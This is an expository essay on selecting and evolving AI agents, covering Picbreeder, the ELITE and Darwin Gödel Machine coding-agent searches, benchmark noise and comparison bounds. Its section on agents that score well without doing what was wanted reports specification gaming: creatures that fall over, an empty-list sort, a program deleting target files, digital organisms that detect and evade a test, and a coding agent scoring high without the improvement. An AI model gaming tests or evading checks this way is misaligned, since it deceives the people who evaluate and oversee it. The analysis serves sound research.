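A breeder has to consider an agent's offspring as well as its behavior, and even a complete test of behavior doesn't show what the offspring will be like. Two agents can behave identically in every situation and still have very different offspring.

Kumar and colleagues found an example on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures much as others breed dogs. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next batch. A small neural network drew each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and returning a color. Visitors couldn't see the networks, but each image showed its network's output for every input the network was built to handle. These judges therefore saw everything the network could do.

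One network had evolved to draw a skull. The researchers rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then took a second network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures are effectively identical, so a judge who looked only at the pictures would have to score the networks equally.

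The networks themselves are very different. Each neuron gives a value for every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons' pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the orderly kind a "unified factored representation" and the disorderly kind a "fractured entangled representation". They compare the first to clean, modular software and the second to spaghetti code.

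The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight might alter how far the mouth opened or make the skull wink, and the picture usually remained a skull. In the trained copy, changing any weight produced a meaningless distortion.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each nonzero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. For the evolved networks, the answer was yes for 63% of the weights in the skull, 86% in a butterfly and 57% in an apple. Gradient-trained networks slimmed down with three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures. The vision-language model is an imperfect judge, but the gap is too large for its errors to explain.

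Mutation changes weights, so these percentages roughly predict how many children would survive a small mutation. The evolved skull would have many recognizable offspring, including some useful variations, while the trained copy would have almost none. The score doesn't measure this difference, which matters only to a breeder who wants to continue toward new skulls or faces. That breeder has a strong reason to prefer the evolved network.

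Even so, the judge wouldn't have to look inside. It could find the difference by scoring a few mutated copies of each network, and Lamb's plan to judge parents by their offspring would do much the same. The orderly network also came from people who selected on pictures alone, so an external judge evidently doesn't prevent good internals.

Kumar and colleagues suspect the fixed target instead. Nobody on Picbreeder had set out to breed that skull. Its ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and one of them already had something like a face, so later versions inherited both features. Gradient descent was used to match the final image directly. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets in place of human selectors. The resulting networks had significantly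 more neurons and connections than the originals. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the problem with breeding by a fixed, external judge is that the judge is fixed, not that it is external.

The evidence is still thin. The skull comparison changes the search algorithm, the presence of a target, the human taste for symmetry, and Picbreeder's habit of starting with tiny networks and adding to them, all at once. It also covers only a few small pictures, and changing one weight explores only the first step of a long search. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training, and their evidence about large models is indirect. Gradient descent can also produce partly orderly internals, as Do and colleagues found when the network had the right depth and wiring, although at best only 18% to 28% of the weights passed their test.

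Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, included a network's internals in its score. They trained a second network to compress the activity patterns of the first, and penalized the first for patterns that the second couldn't reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly produced nearly the same image from visibly more regular parts. They also tried the penalty on division modulo 97, a task on which a small network built like a language model memorizes its training examples long before it can solve new ones. With the penalty, the network reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about one-twelfth of the usual training steps, not counting those used to train the second network.

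So a score for internals can improve performance, at least in gradient training, and nobody has to understand the internals to calculate it. A judge that only follows simple rules could apply this score.

### A breeder that reads the code

Source code is much easier to read than network weights, and coding agents now have a method that reads candidates instead of scoring them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, use the term "evaluate-and-select" for the usual approach, in which results on tasks decide which agents or lineages continue. Their alternative is called ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate. Each generation has five steps:

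1. A language model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
2. The model builds each improvement into its own copy of the parent, which gives seven children.
3. Scripts remove any child that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or changes files outside the permitted area.
4. The model compares the remaining children and reads the most promising ones in full. It looks for mechanisms that complement, duplicate or conflict with each other.
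5. The model writes the compatible mechanisms into a fresh copy of the parent. If this copy passes a stricter set of checks, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

No child attempts a benchmark task at any point in this loop.

In one generation, one child reported a command's exit status, which shows whether the command failed, but timed out on large outputs. Another could read large outputs but didn't report the status. ELITE combined the two into a version that returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct status. Selecting either child by score would have lost the other's improvement. ELITE can also leave out a child's flaws, which selection would pass on with the rest.

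Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, two systems that use task results to guide the search. All three started from the same agent and used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two score-based systems evolved on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems set in real code repositories. The researchers then tested all three systems on those tasks and on two held-out tests of 50 tasks each, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The scores are averages over three runs.

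| | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task runs during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Tokens, in millions | – | 2,900 | 2,100 | 80 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

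On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind the better of its rivals, although they had practiced on those tasks and it had not. On both held-out tests, its worst run matched or beat the best run of either rival. The pattern was similar with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus: ELITE was further behind on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% against 50.0% and 48.3%) but ahead on the other two tests. The agent that ELITE had evolved with DeepSeek also beat its rivals' agents on all three tests when the researchers switched it to Qwen without further changes.

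ELITE also improved an established agent, mini-swe-agent, running on the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Over ten rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and its two held-out scores rose by 8 and 6 points.

The savings are real, but comparing hours overstates them because the Darwin Gödel Machine built one child at a time, while ELITE built up to seven in parallel. The search budgets also differed, with ELITE stopping after ten generations and the others after about 800 task runs.

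The researchers also tested versions of ELITE with parts removed or replaced, and these say more about judging than the main comparison does.

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Seven children, keep the one with the best score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Seven children, a language model picks one | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
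| One child, keep it if it passes the checks | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Full ELITE without the checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

Keeping the child with the best score is ordinary breeding, with 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks as the test. This method scored highest on SWE-bench Pro but lower than ELITE on the held-out tests. When the language model chose a single child without seeing scores, it did worse than selection by score on two of the three tests. So ELITE's advantage seems to come from combining children, and reading code isn't clearly a better way to choose between them. The three versions that keep a single child had only one run each, and one task is worth about 2 points, so small gaps are weak evidence.

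The one-child version had no selection beyond the checks, yet its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 81.7%. In this run, most of the gain came from the language model's proposals.

The same version stayed at 64.0% on both held-out tests, even though no SWE-bench Pro result had guided it. Ren and colleagues warn that repeated selection on a fixed test can produce agents adapted to that test. That may have happened to the two score-based systems, but the one-child run has the same lopsided pattern without such selection. Perhaps the starting agent had faults that mattered most on SWE-bench Pro.

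When the researchers removed ELITE's checks, the final agents did worse than the starting agent on all three tests. The checks after step 5 run the new agent through a few set situations to see whether it calls its tools correctly, keeps its messages in order and stops within its limits. In one run that Ren and colleagues analyzed in detail, two of the seven combined agents failed, one for using tools in the wrong order and the other for exceeding a limit on calls. The earlier check rejected seven of 48 children, six of them by mistake. These checks are still a pass-or-fail form of external judging, and they do the same job as the interface check that Lamb's judge would run before scoring.

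The checks don't show whether an agent has improved. In the same run, the score on SWE-bench Pro fell after two of the five accepted updates, and ELITE continued from the weaker agent each time because nothing in the loop measured the drop.

Reading can replace scoring in this case because the genotype is ordinary code and the language model knows a lot about programming. That knowledge would not help it read a list of network weights. But Ren and colleagues still had to run the finished agents on 160 benchmark tasks to find out that ELITE had worked.

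## When agents score well without doing what was wanted

The dog-show argument relies on the test measuring the performance the breeder wants, which it often doesn't. Selection favors every heritable way of getting a high score, intended or not, and an unintended way prevails if random changes produce it first or if it scores higher.

Suppose one child in 100 stumbles on a trick that raises the score, and one in 10,000 takes the first step toward the intended skill. The trick will appear first about 99% of the time. After that, the intended skill has even less chance, because a child making a clumsy first attempt at it has to compete with parents that already do the trick well.

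Lehman and colleagues describe a harmless case in which evolution was much more likely to find another solution than the textbook one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici bred small robots to drive toward a light. The textbook design connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers toward the light with slight turns. Many of the evolved robots spun their way there instead. A very large share of the possible genotypes produces spinning, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance of settings. Spinning also turned out to be more robust.

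In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolution strategy exploited a bug to score more than it could have by playing normally. It found a sequence of moves that finishes the first level without starting the next. The platforms then blink and points accumulate for as long as the game runs. The bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

### Falling, toppling and empty lists

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to walk, crawl or slither. The fitness function was a creature's average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned their height into speed, and some somersaulted to keep moving. A tall body is also much easier to reach by mutation than a working leg. Sims had to give each creature time to collapse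 before scoring began, so that being tall would not raise its score.

Peter Krcah's repair worked less well. He bred similar creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a motionless tower, whose center of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored them by the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as much, but when he watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

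Similar problems occur in GenProg, a program that repairs software by breeding patches. Its fitness function is the number of test cases a patched program passes. For a faulty sorting program, researchers wrote tests that checked whether the output was in order. The winning program always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases they collected, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior eventually led to proper repairs.

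Agents can score well by exploiting a pattern in how a test presents its tasks. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune bred neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. A network got a reward or a punishment for what it ate, and the experimenters changed which objects were poisonous every generation so that offspring couldn't inherit the answer. The high scorers had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other item. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

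Whether a result counts as cheating depends on what the breeder wanted, and the score doesn't record that. Chaumont, Egli and Adami, in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, rebuilt Sims's system and bred creatures to throw a block. Fitness was the distance from the block, once it had come to rest, to the center of gravity of the rest of the creature, so rolling counted as much as flying. When the block's shape could also evolve, it started as a cube and became flatter and flatter, and the flatter blocks went farther. One creature spun the block with two arms before letting go, and the spin drove the block forward when it hit the ground. Chaumont and colleagues had hoped for varied throwing techniques and reported no fix, but an engineer who wanted a long flight would have called the same creatures failures.

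### Traits that nobody scored

Even a test that measures the right thing can change agents for the worse, because selection also changes traits that aren't in the score. Breeders call such a change a correlated response. The reasoning behind the breeder's equation applies here too. Let *y* be any trait outside the score, and let $b_y$ be the slope of the children's *y* plotted against their parents' scores. The expected change in *y* is then

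$$R_y = b_y S$$

Suppose that in the imaginary population with a selection differential of 14 points, each extra point in the parents' scores goes with 20 more lines of code in the children. One round of selection then adds 280 lines per agent, though nobody asked for longer programs. If the relationship is negative instead, the unscored trait declines as the score improves.

William Muir's hens are the best-known example from farming. Commercial breeders had selected one line of hens for productivity in single-bird cages. But farmers usually keep hens in groups, where they peck each other, sometimes fatally. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an alternative that began in 1982. Muir housed the daughters of each rooster together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on its results. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68%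 in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Over the same program, egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen housed. This figure also reflects survival, because hens that die stay in the count.

Craig and Muir (1996) compared this line with the commercial line and an unselected control in a companion paper, also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*. All the hens had intact beaks. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) gives the share of hens in cages of 12 that had died by 58 weeks of age.

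| Line | Basis for choosing parents | Deaths in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Productivity in single-hen cages | 89% |
| Control | None | 54% |
| Group-selected | Family's results in a shared cage | 20% |

When each hen had a cage to herself, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, so selection had produced what the breeders scored. But in cages of 12, the group-selected hens laid more than either of the other lines.

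A hen alone in a cage has nobody to peck, so her score leaves out her effect on other hens. Breeding theory separates the direct effect *d* of a hen's genes on her own output from their associative effect *a* on each cage mate. Her total contribution to a cage of *n* hens is

$$d + (n-1)\,a$$

A hen might have genes that add 10 eggs to her own output and reduce each neighbor's by 2. Tested alone, she lays 10 more eggs than average. In a cage of 12, she reduces her 11 neighbors' output by 22 eggs in total, so the cage produces 12 fewer eggs than it would with an average hen in her place. If genes that help their carrier tend to harm its neighbors, selecting individuals makes the harm worse. Selecting whole cages by their total output accounts for both effects.

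The hen comparison is an imperfect test of this theory. The commercial line had gone through about 20 more years of breeding than the control, under a company's program. Muir's team also kept the lights at full strength and left the beaks untrimmed so that pecking would show fully, whereas commercial farms dim the lights and trim beaks to limit it.

A quail experiment that Muir and colleagues describe is better controlled. The researchers selected two groups for body weight by the same procedure, in cages of 16. The only difference was that one group shared cages with half-siblings and the other with random birds. Weight showed no significant response to selection in the group with random cage mates. The response was about ten times as large in the half-sibling group, which also had a lower death rate from fighting and cannibalism (6.6%, compared with 8.5%). *The prospects of selection for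 social genetic effects to improve welfare* cites similar results for population size in flour beetles and leaf area in a small plant, which responded to selection of groups but not of individuals.

A popular version of the story changes the experiment. ProSocial World (2016) describes Muir breeding from the best layer in each nine-hen cage and getting a hyper-aggressive strain. In Muir's own papers, the birds with the high death rate came from the commercial line, which was selected in single-hen cages. The retelling also uses "super chicken" to mean the top individual layer, but Muir told Purdue Alumnus that the super birds were really the breed "where everyone gets along".

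Correlated responses can also be beneficial. The group-selected hens survived heat better than the other two lines, although nobody had selected them for heat tolerance.

Breeding has gone less well in pedigree dogs. In *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health*, Bannasch, Famula and colleagues (2021) estimated inbreeding in 227 breeds from DNA tests of 49,378 dogs. On their scale, the offspring of first cousins score 0.0625 and the offspring of a brother and sister 0.25. The average breed scored 0.249, and only 12 breeds were below 0.10. For 162 of the breeds, the researchers also had insurance records of non-routine veterinary care, mostly from Sweden.

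| Inbreeding | Breeds | Care events per 10,000 dog-years | Difference from mixed-breed dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-breed dogs | – | 1,265 | – |
| Below 0.125 | 11 | 1,282 | +1% |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 66 | 1,537 | +22% |
| Above 0.25 | 85 | 1,626 | +29% |

The 14 flat-faced breeds also had more events, with a median of 1,829 compared with 1,508 in the others. Among the others, size made more difference than inbreeding. In the researchers' model, a 60 kg breed needs 37% more care than a 5 kg breed with the same inbreeding, while raising a 30 kg breed's inbreeding from zero to 0.40 adds 10%.

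Breeders chose the flat faces and large bodies, so the illness that comes with them is a correlated response. Inbreeding has a different cause. Many breeds had few founders, and their studbooks have been closed to outsiders for about a century, so dogs often inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents. *The Association between the Abundance of Homozygous Deleterious Variants and the Morbidity* cites studies that found two copies of a harmful variant more often in breed dogs than in wolves. A small, closed population would have this problem whatever trait the judges rewarded. The Danish-Swedish Farmdog and a few other breeds combine a consistent type with little inbreeding, so a breed can be uniform without being highly inbred.

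These figures are breed averages and show an association, with plenty of exceptions. Basenjis and Collies are highly inbred but need little care, while Pomeranians are less inbred and need a lot. Bannasch and colleagues suggest that some inbred breeds may have lost their harmful variants.

### What the safeguards catch

Current coding agents have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, specifically false reports of having used a tool. One agent got a high score without the intended improvement, and the recorded lineage of code changes helped the researchers notice.

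The usual first defense is a held-out test, which catches gains that depend on particular tasks or on accidents of the original test, as long as the new test doesn't repeat those accidents. The food-and-poison networks, for example, would have failed a test in random order. But Sims's creatures would fall just as fast on new ground, an empty list passes any new sorting test that checks only the order, and the commercial hens would have done well in a second set of single-hen cages. A held-out test therefore needs different conditions as well as different tasks. Adrian Thompson bred a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of his lab. Testing it on another chip or in a warmer room would have revealed these limits.

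Random variation in the test also helps less than one might expect. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, so organisms evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

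Keeping the scoring code and the answers out of the agents' reach prevents tampering. In one GenProg experiment, the scoring function compared each program's output with target files, and one program deleted those files. The function then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. Agents that write proofs for the Lean proof checker already have some protection, because the checker is a separate program.

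Protected scoring code can still apply a bad rule, or a good rule in a situation nobody foresaw. In a 1997 class tournament, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, and an evolved player won many games, with no tampering with the scoring, by moving extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

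Scoring traits separately can reveal that one is getting worse while another improves, if someone measures both. This approach worked well when Peter Bentley bred furniture designs with separate scores for having a flat top, standing upright under a load and being light enough to carry. Several usable tables evolved, and one of them, once built, stayed in use for nearly two decades.

Combining criteria that compete is harder. Chaumont and colleagues rewarded some catapults for both aim and distance. The creatures evolved to throw in the right direction, but the blocks landed far from the target because distance still earned points. In *Emergent Morphology*, walking figures were also scored on how they used their heads. Locomotion improved in every population, but often through poor use of the head, which some figures swung wildly or used as a foot. The work describes choosing the weights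 as "not trivial". A minimum standard for each criterion would stop a long throw from making up for bad aim, but someone would still have to choose the minimum.

Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look at their evolved solutions regularly, which is how Krcah found his toppling poles. Marc Schoenauer's team bred models of underground rock layers that scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. Inspection works when the result looks wrong to someone who knows the subject, so it can miss problems like that of the food-and-poison networks. They ate correctly, and the problem appeared only when someone analyzed how they did it.

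A solution that looks like a scoring error can turn out to be correct. Babak Hodjat's team bred rules for routing a signal and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. They suspected a scoring error, but when they tested every possible case, the solution was correct. People can't examine every agent this closely, but if the lineage is recorded, they can start with the change just before a sudden jump in score.

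### Gains that carry over

Many evolved improvements do hold up outside the test that produced them. Zhang and colleagues tried the best agents from their main runs with other language models and on a benchmark that the search had not used.

| Change from the original run | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 19.0% | 59.5% |
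| o3-mini replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The first two rows are evidence only that the gains didn't depend on one language model, because the 200 tasks included tasks that had guided the search. The last two rows come from held-out tests. An agent evolved mainly on Python exercises also did nearly as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them.

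In the later comparison by Ren and colleagues, however, the same method's gains didn't carry over to the held-out tests. The starting agents may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues began with an agent that had two basic tools and could edit a file only by replacing all of it, so a better editing tool helped almost everywhere. Ren and colleagues' starting agent already solved most of the held-out tasks, so it probably had fewer general faults to fix.

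## How finely a score can tell agents apart

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the starting agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 50%, a gap that almost any test would reveal. A breeder usually has to choose between agents that are much closer in ability, and how well selection works then depends on how small a difference the score can reliably show.

Score granularity is the smallest difference between agents that the score can register. If the judge of the cleaning robots counts whole rooms, a robot that leaves half a room dirty loses the same point as one that leaves a few crumbs. Noise is a separate problem, since the same robot may clean 14 rooms today and 12 tomorrow. Validity, or whether the score measures the right thing, is also separate. Sims's creatures scored well by falling over, so their score lacked validity. Measuring clean floor in square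 centimeters would make the robots' score finer, but it wouldn't help with noise or with a robot that pushed dirt under the rug.

### Two points apart on 60 tasks

A benchmark of 60 pass-or-fail tasks has 61 possible scores, about 1.7 percentage points apart. Suppose one agent can solve 50% of all tasks of this kind and another can solve 52%. The possible scores are just close enough together to show this difference, but each agent attempts only 60 tasks, and luck affects which ones.

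If the agents get separate random sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times 0.50}{60}+\frac{0.52\times 0.48}{60}}\approx 0.091$$

or 9.1 points. The true gap of 2 points is only 0.22 standard errors. A bell curve centered 0.22 standard errors above zero has 59% of its area above zero, so the better agent comes out ahead about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A coin flip would manage 50%. The same calculation gives the other figures for separate tasks.

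| Tasks | Step in the score | Correct ranking, separate tasks | Correct ranking, shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7 points | 59% | 62% |
| 200 | 0.5 points | 66% | 71% |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 74% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 points | 90% | 96% |

Even testing these two agents on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would often rank them in the wrong order. The main obstacle is noise, since even the 60-task score has steps smaller than the gap between them.

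Giving both agents the same tasks helps because a hard task tends to lower both scores. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

For agents near 50%, the first two terms add up to about 0.5 per task. The covariance is zero on separate tasks and usually positive on shared ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance with shared tasks is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. That is 0.25 here, so sharing the tasks reduces the noise as much as doubling their number. The last column of the table uses this rule. A parent and its child should be more alike than two unrelated models, which would reduce the noise further.

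The Huxley-Gödel Machine loses this advantage because it draws random tasks for each agent. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) observed in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* that agents that drew easier tasks got high scores by chance.

### What reruns can and can't fix

Rerunning a test removes only part of the noise. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a language model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose one agent solves the same 50 out of 100 questions on every run and another solves the same 52. A different set of 100 questions would typically shift each count by about 5, so the two extra correct answers are very little evidence that the second agent is better in general.

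Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the total noise when two models answer the same questions, so averaging over reruns can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test if the analyst ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error to about a quarter but require 36 times as many runs.

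Repeated runs can also make a coarse score finer if the agent's results vary between runs. Ten runs of 60 tasks give a score with steps of 0.17 percentage points, which can separate an agent that solves a certain task 40% of the time from one that solves it 50%. If agents always do the same thing, extra runs add no information, and the breeder needs more tasks.

Experimenters often underestimate how uncertain their scores are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

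Selection adds to the problem because it favors lucky agents. If 20 agents all have a true success rate of 50% and each attempts its own random set of 60 tasks, the top score will be about 62% on average. The winner's children inherit none of those 12 extra points, which is one reason heritability can be low.

### Counting the bits in a verdict

Information theory gives another way to measure what a breeder learns from a test. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict with *k* equally likely outcomes conveys log₂ *k* bits, which for a population of 20 agents gives these limits:

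| Verdict | Possible outcomes | Bits, at most | Bits per agent tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical scores for all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The best agent | 20 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| The best half | 184,756 | 17.5 | 0.9 |
| A full ranking | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 3.1 |

A verdict reaches its limit only if it is always right and the breeder had no idea of the outcome beforehand. A comparison that is right with probability *r*, and otherwise wrong at random, conveys at most

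$$1+r\log_2 r+(1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

bits. At 90% reliability, that is about half a bit. At 59%, the figure for the 60-task comparison, it is about 0.02 bits, so a breeder would need more than 40 such comparisons to learn as much as from one reliable comparison.

People have argued for years about how to count bits in evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2007, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection. By his count, if two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection keeps one in eight and provides 3 bits. DNA copying makes about one error per 100 million bases, so he concluded that selection could protect no more than 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

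Yudkowsky's own simulation didn't support this. Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and reported that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would be enough for the entire human genome. Yudkowsky then advised against citing his calculation, though he still thought a rate on the order of one bit per generation fitted the history of life.

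Commenters counted the bits differently. One pointed out that dividing *n* organisms into a better and a worse half takes about *n* bits, and that a round of two-way contests yields *n*/2 bits. Another cited work by David MacKay in which a population gains about one bit per generation from mutation alone, but up to the order of √*G* bits with recombination, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits.

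Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several quantities. Naming the best 10 of 20 agents takes 17.5 bits. The change in the population is much smaller on the measure used in *Selection As Noisy Channel*:

$$D=\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of type *i* before selection and $q_i$ is its share afterward. When the breeder keeps the best 10 of 20 agents, each chosen agent's share rises from 1/20 to 1/10, so *D* is 1 bit. If all agents have the same chance of reproducing, *D* is zero.

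Neither count measures how much useful design an agent contains. The breeder learns from a verdict which agents did better, but not which of their many differences was responsible.

### How far comparisons can take a search

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, used this kind of counting to prove a limit on search. It applies to any program that learns about the scores only by comparing them, however cleverly it generates new candidates. The idea of the proof is short:

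1. Fix the program's random choices in advance. After that, only the results of comparisons can change what it does.
2. Each comparison has two possible results, so *n* comparisons have at most 2ⁿ outcomes. The program can therefore end with at most 2ⁿ different answers.
3. If the best solution could be anywhere, the program needs enough possible answers for one of them to be close to it wherever it is.
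4. If that takes *N* answers, then 2ⁿ must be at least *N*, so *n* must be at least log₂ *N*.

Tolerating failures hardly helps. A program that has to succeed only half the time saves just one comparison.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 numerical settings between 0 and 1, and the breeder wants each within 0.01 of its best value. Each value the program can return for a setting covers an interval of width 0.02, so the program needs at least 50 possible values per setting, or 50¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers in total. Choosing among them takes at least 1,000 × log₂ 50, or about 5,644, comparisons. Halving the permitted error adds another 1,000 comparisons. These minimums hold even for a very easy problem in which the score measures the distance to the best settings.

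The minimum number of generations depends on the type of verdict. If every generation has 20 new agents and the judge compares them only with each other, the search takes at least 1,306 generations when the judge names only the best agent, 323 when it names the best half, and 93 when it ranks all 20 and the program uses the whole ranking. Larger populations help little when the judge names only the best, because the number of bits in the verdict grows with the logarithm of the population size. *Lower Bounds for Evolution Strategies* notes that later work has used bounds of this kind to design better algorithms for parallel testing.

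Rules that only divide agents into parents and non-parents give at most one bit per test. Teytaud and Gelly constructed a case in which a full ranking does much better. In two dimensions, their program tests the three corners of a triangle. The order of the three scores identifies which of six pieces contains the best point, and the search continues inside that piece. In nine dimensions the shape has ten corners, and ranking them distinguishes 3,628,800 pieces, whereas choosing the best five has only 252 outcomes. They had to design the score so that the order always identified the right piece. With real agents, noise would scramble much of a full ranking, so the breeder would learn less from it.

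A program that uses the size of each score can get around the bound, but a 60-task average has only 61 possible values, so it conveys at most 5.9 bits about each agent. *Comparison-Based Algorithms are Robust and Randomized Algorithms are Anytime* (Gelly, Ruette and Teytaud, 2007) also proves that using only comparisons loses nothing in the worst case when the scale of the scores is unknown. If a program succeeds however the scale is stretched or squeezed, it also succeeds when given made-up scores in the same order as the real ones, because some distortion of the scale would have produced exactly those scores. With the made-up scores, the program uses only the order of the real ones.

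The bound doesn't rule out breeding language models, even though they have billions of weights. The evolution strategy of Qiu and colleagues improved one with 30 copies per round. The 1,000-setting example needs so many comparisons because the breeder accepts only one precise solution. If one genotype in a million is good enough, the minimum drops to about 20 comparisons, however many settings there are, though a real search can need far more. A trained model probably has many good genotypes close to it, which would explain why so few copies were enough.

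The example also assumes that the best solution is equally likely to be anywhere. When a language model proposes the changes to a coding agent, the model already contains a lot of information about what good code looks like, so the search doesn't have to get that information from comparisons.

### A prisoner breeds flies

The comparison bound limits how fast a search can learn, and mutation limits how much of what it learns the population can keep. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, explores this with a story about a prisoner, Alice, who wants to send a message to Bob. She catches wild fruit flies in her cell, breeds them for many generations and releases them on an agreed day. Her message is the criterion she used to choose parents. Bob catches one fly, sequences its genome and decodes the message.

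The most information Alice can send this way measures how much information selection can store in a genome. Bob gets only one fly because each fly has to carry the whole message, just as each member of a species carries the information needed to build it.

In Watkins's model, a genome is a string of *L* bits, and Alice's criterion is an ideal string. She keeps the half of the population that matches it best, and mutation flips each bit of each child with probability *u*. She can keep the whole population identical to the ideal as long as more than half of the children have no mutations, which is true for genomes of up to about 0.69/*u* bits.

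With recombination, the breeder can do far better by using very long genomes. In the model, each bit of a child comes from a randomly chosen parent, and the capacity approaches about 0.115/*u*².

| Mutation rate per bit | Short, identical genomes | Long genomes with recombination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 bits | 11 bits |
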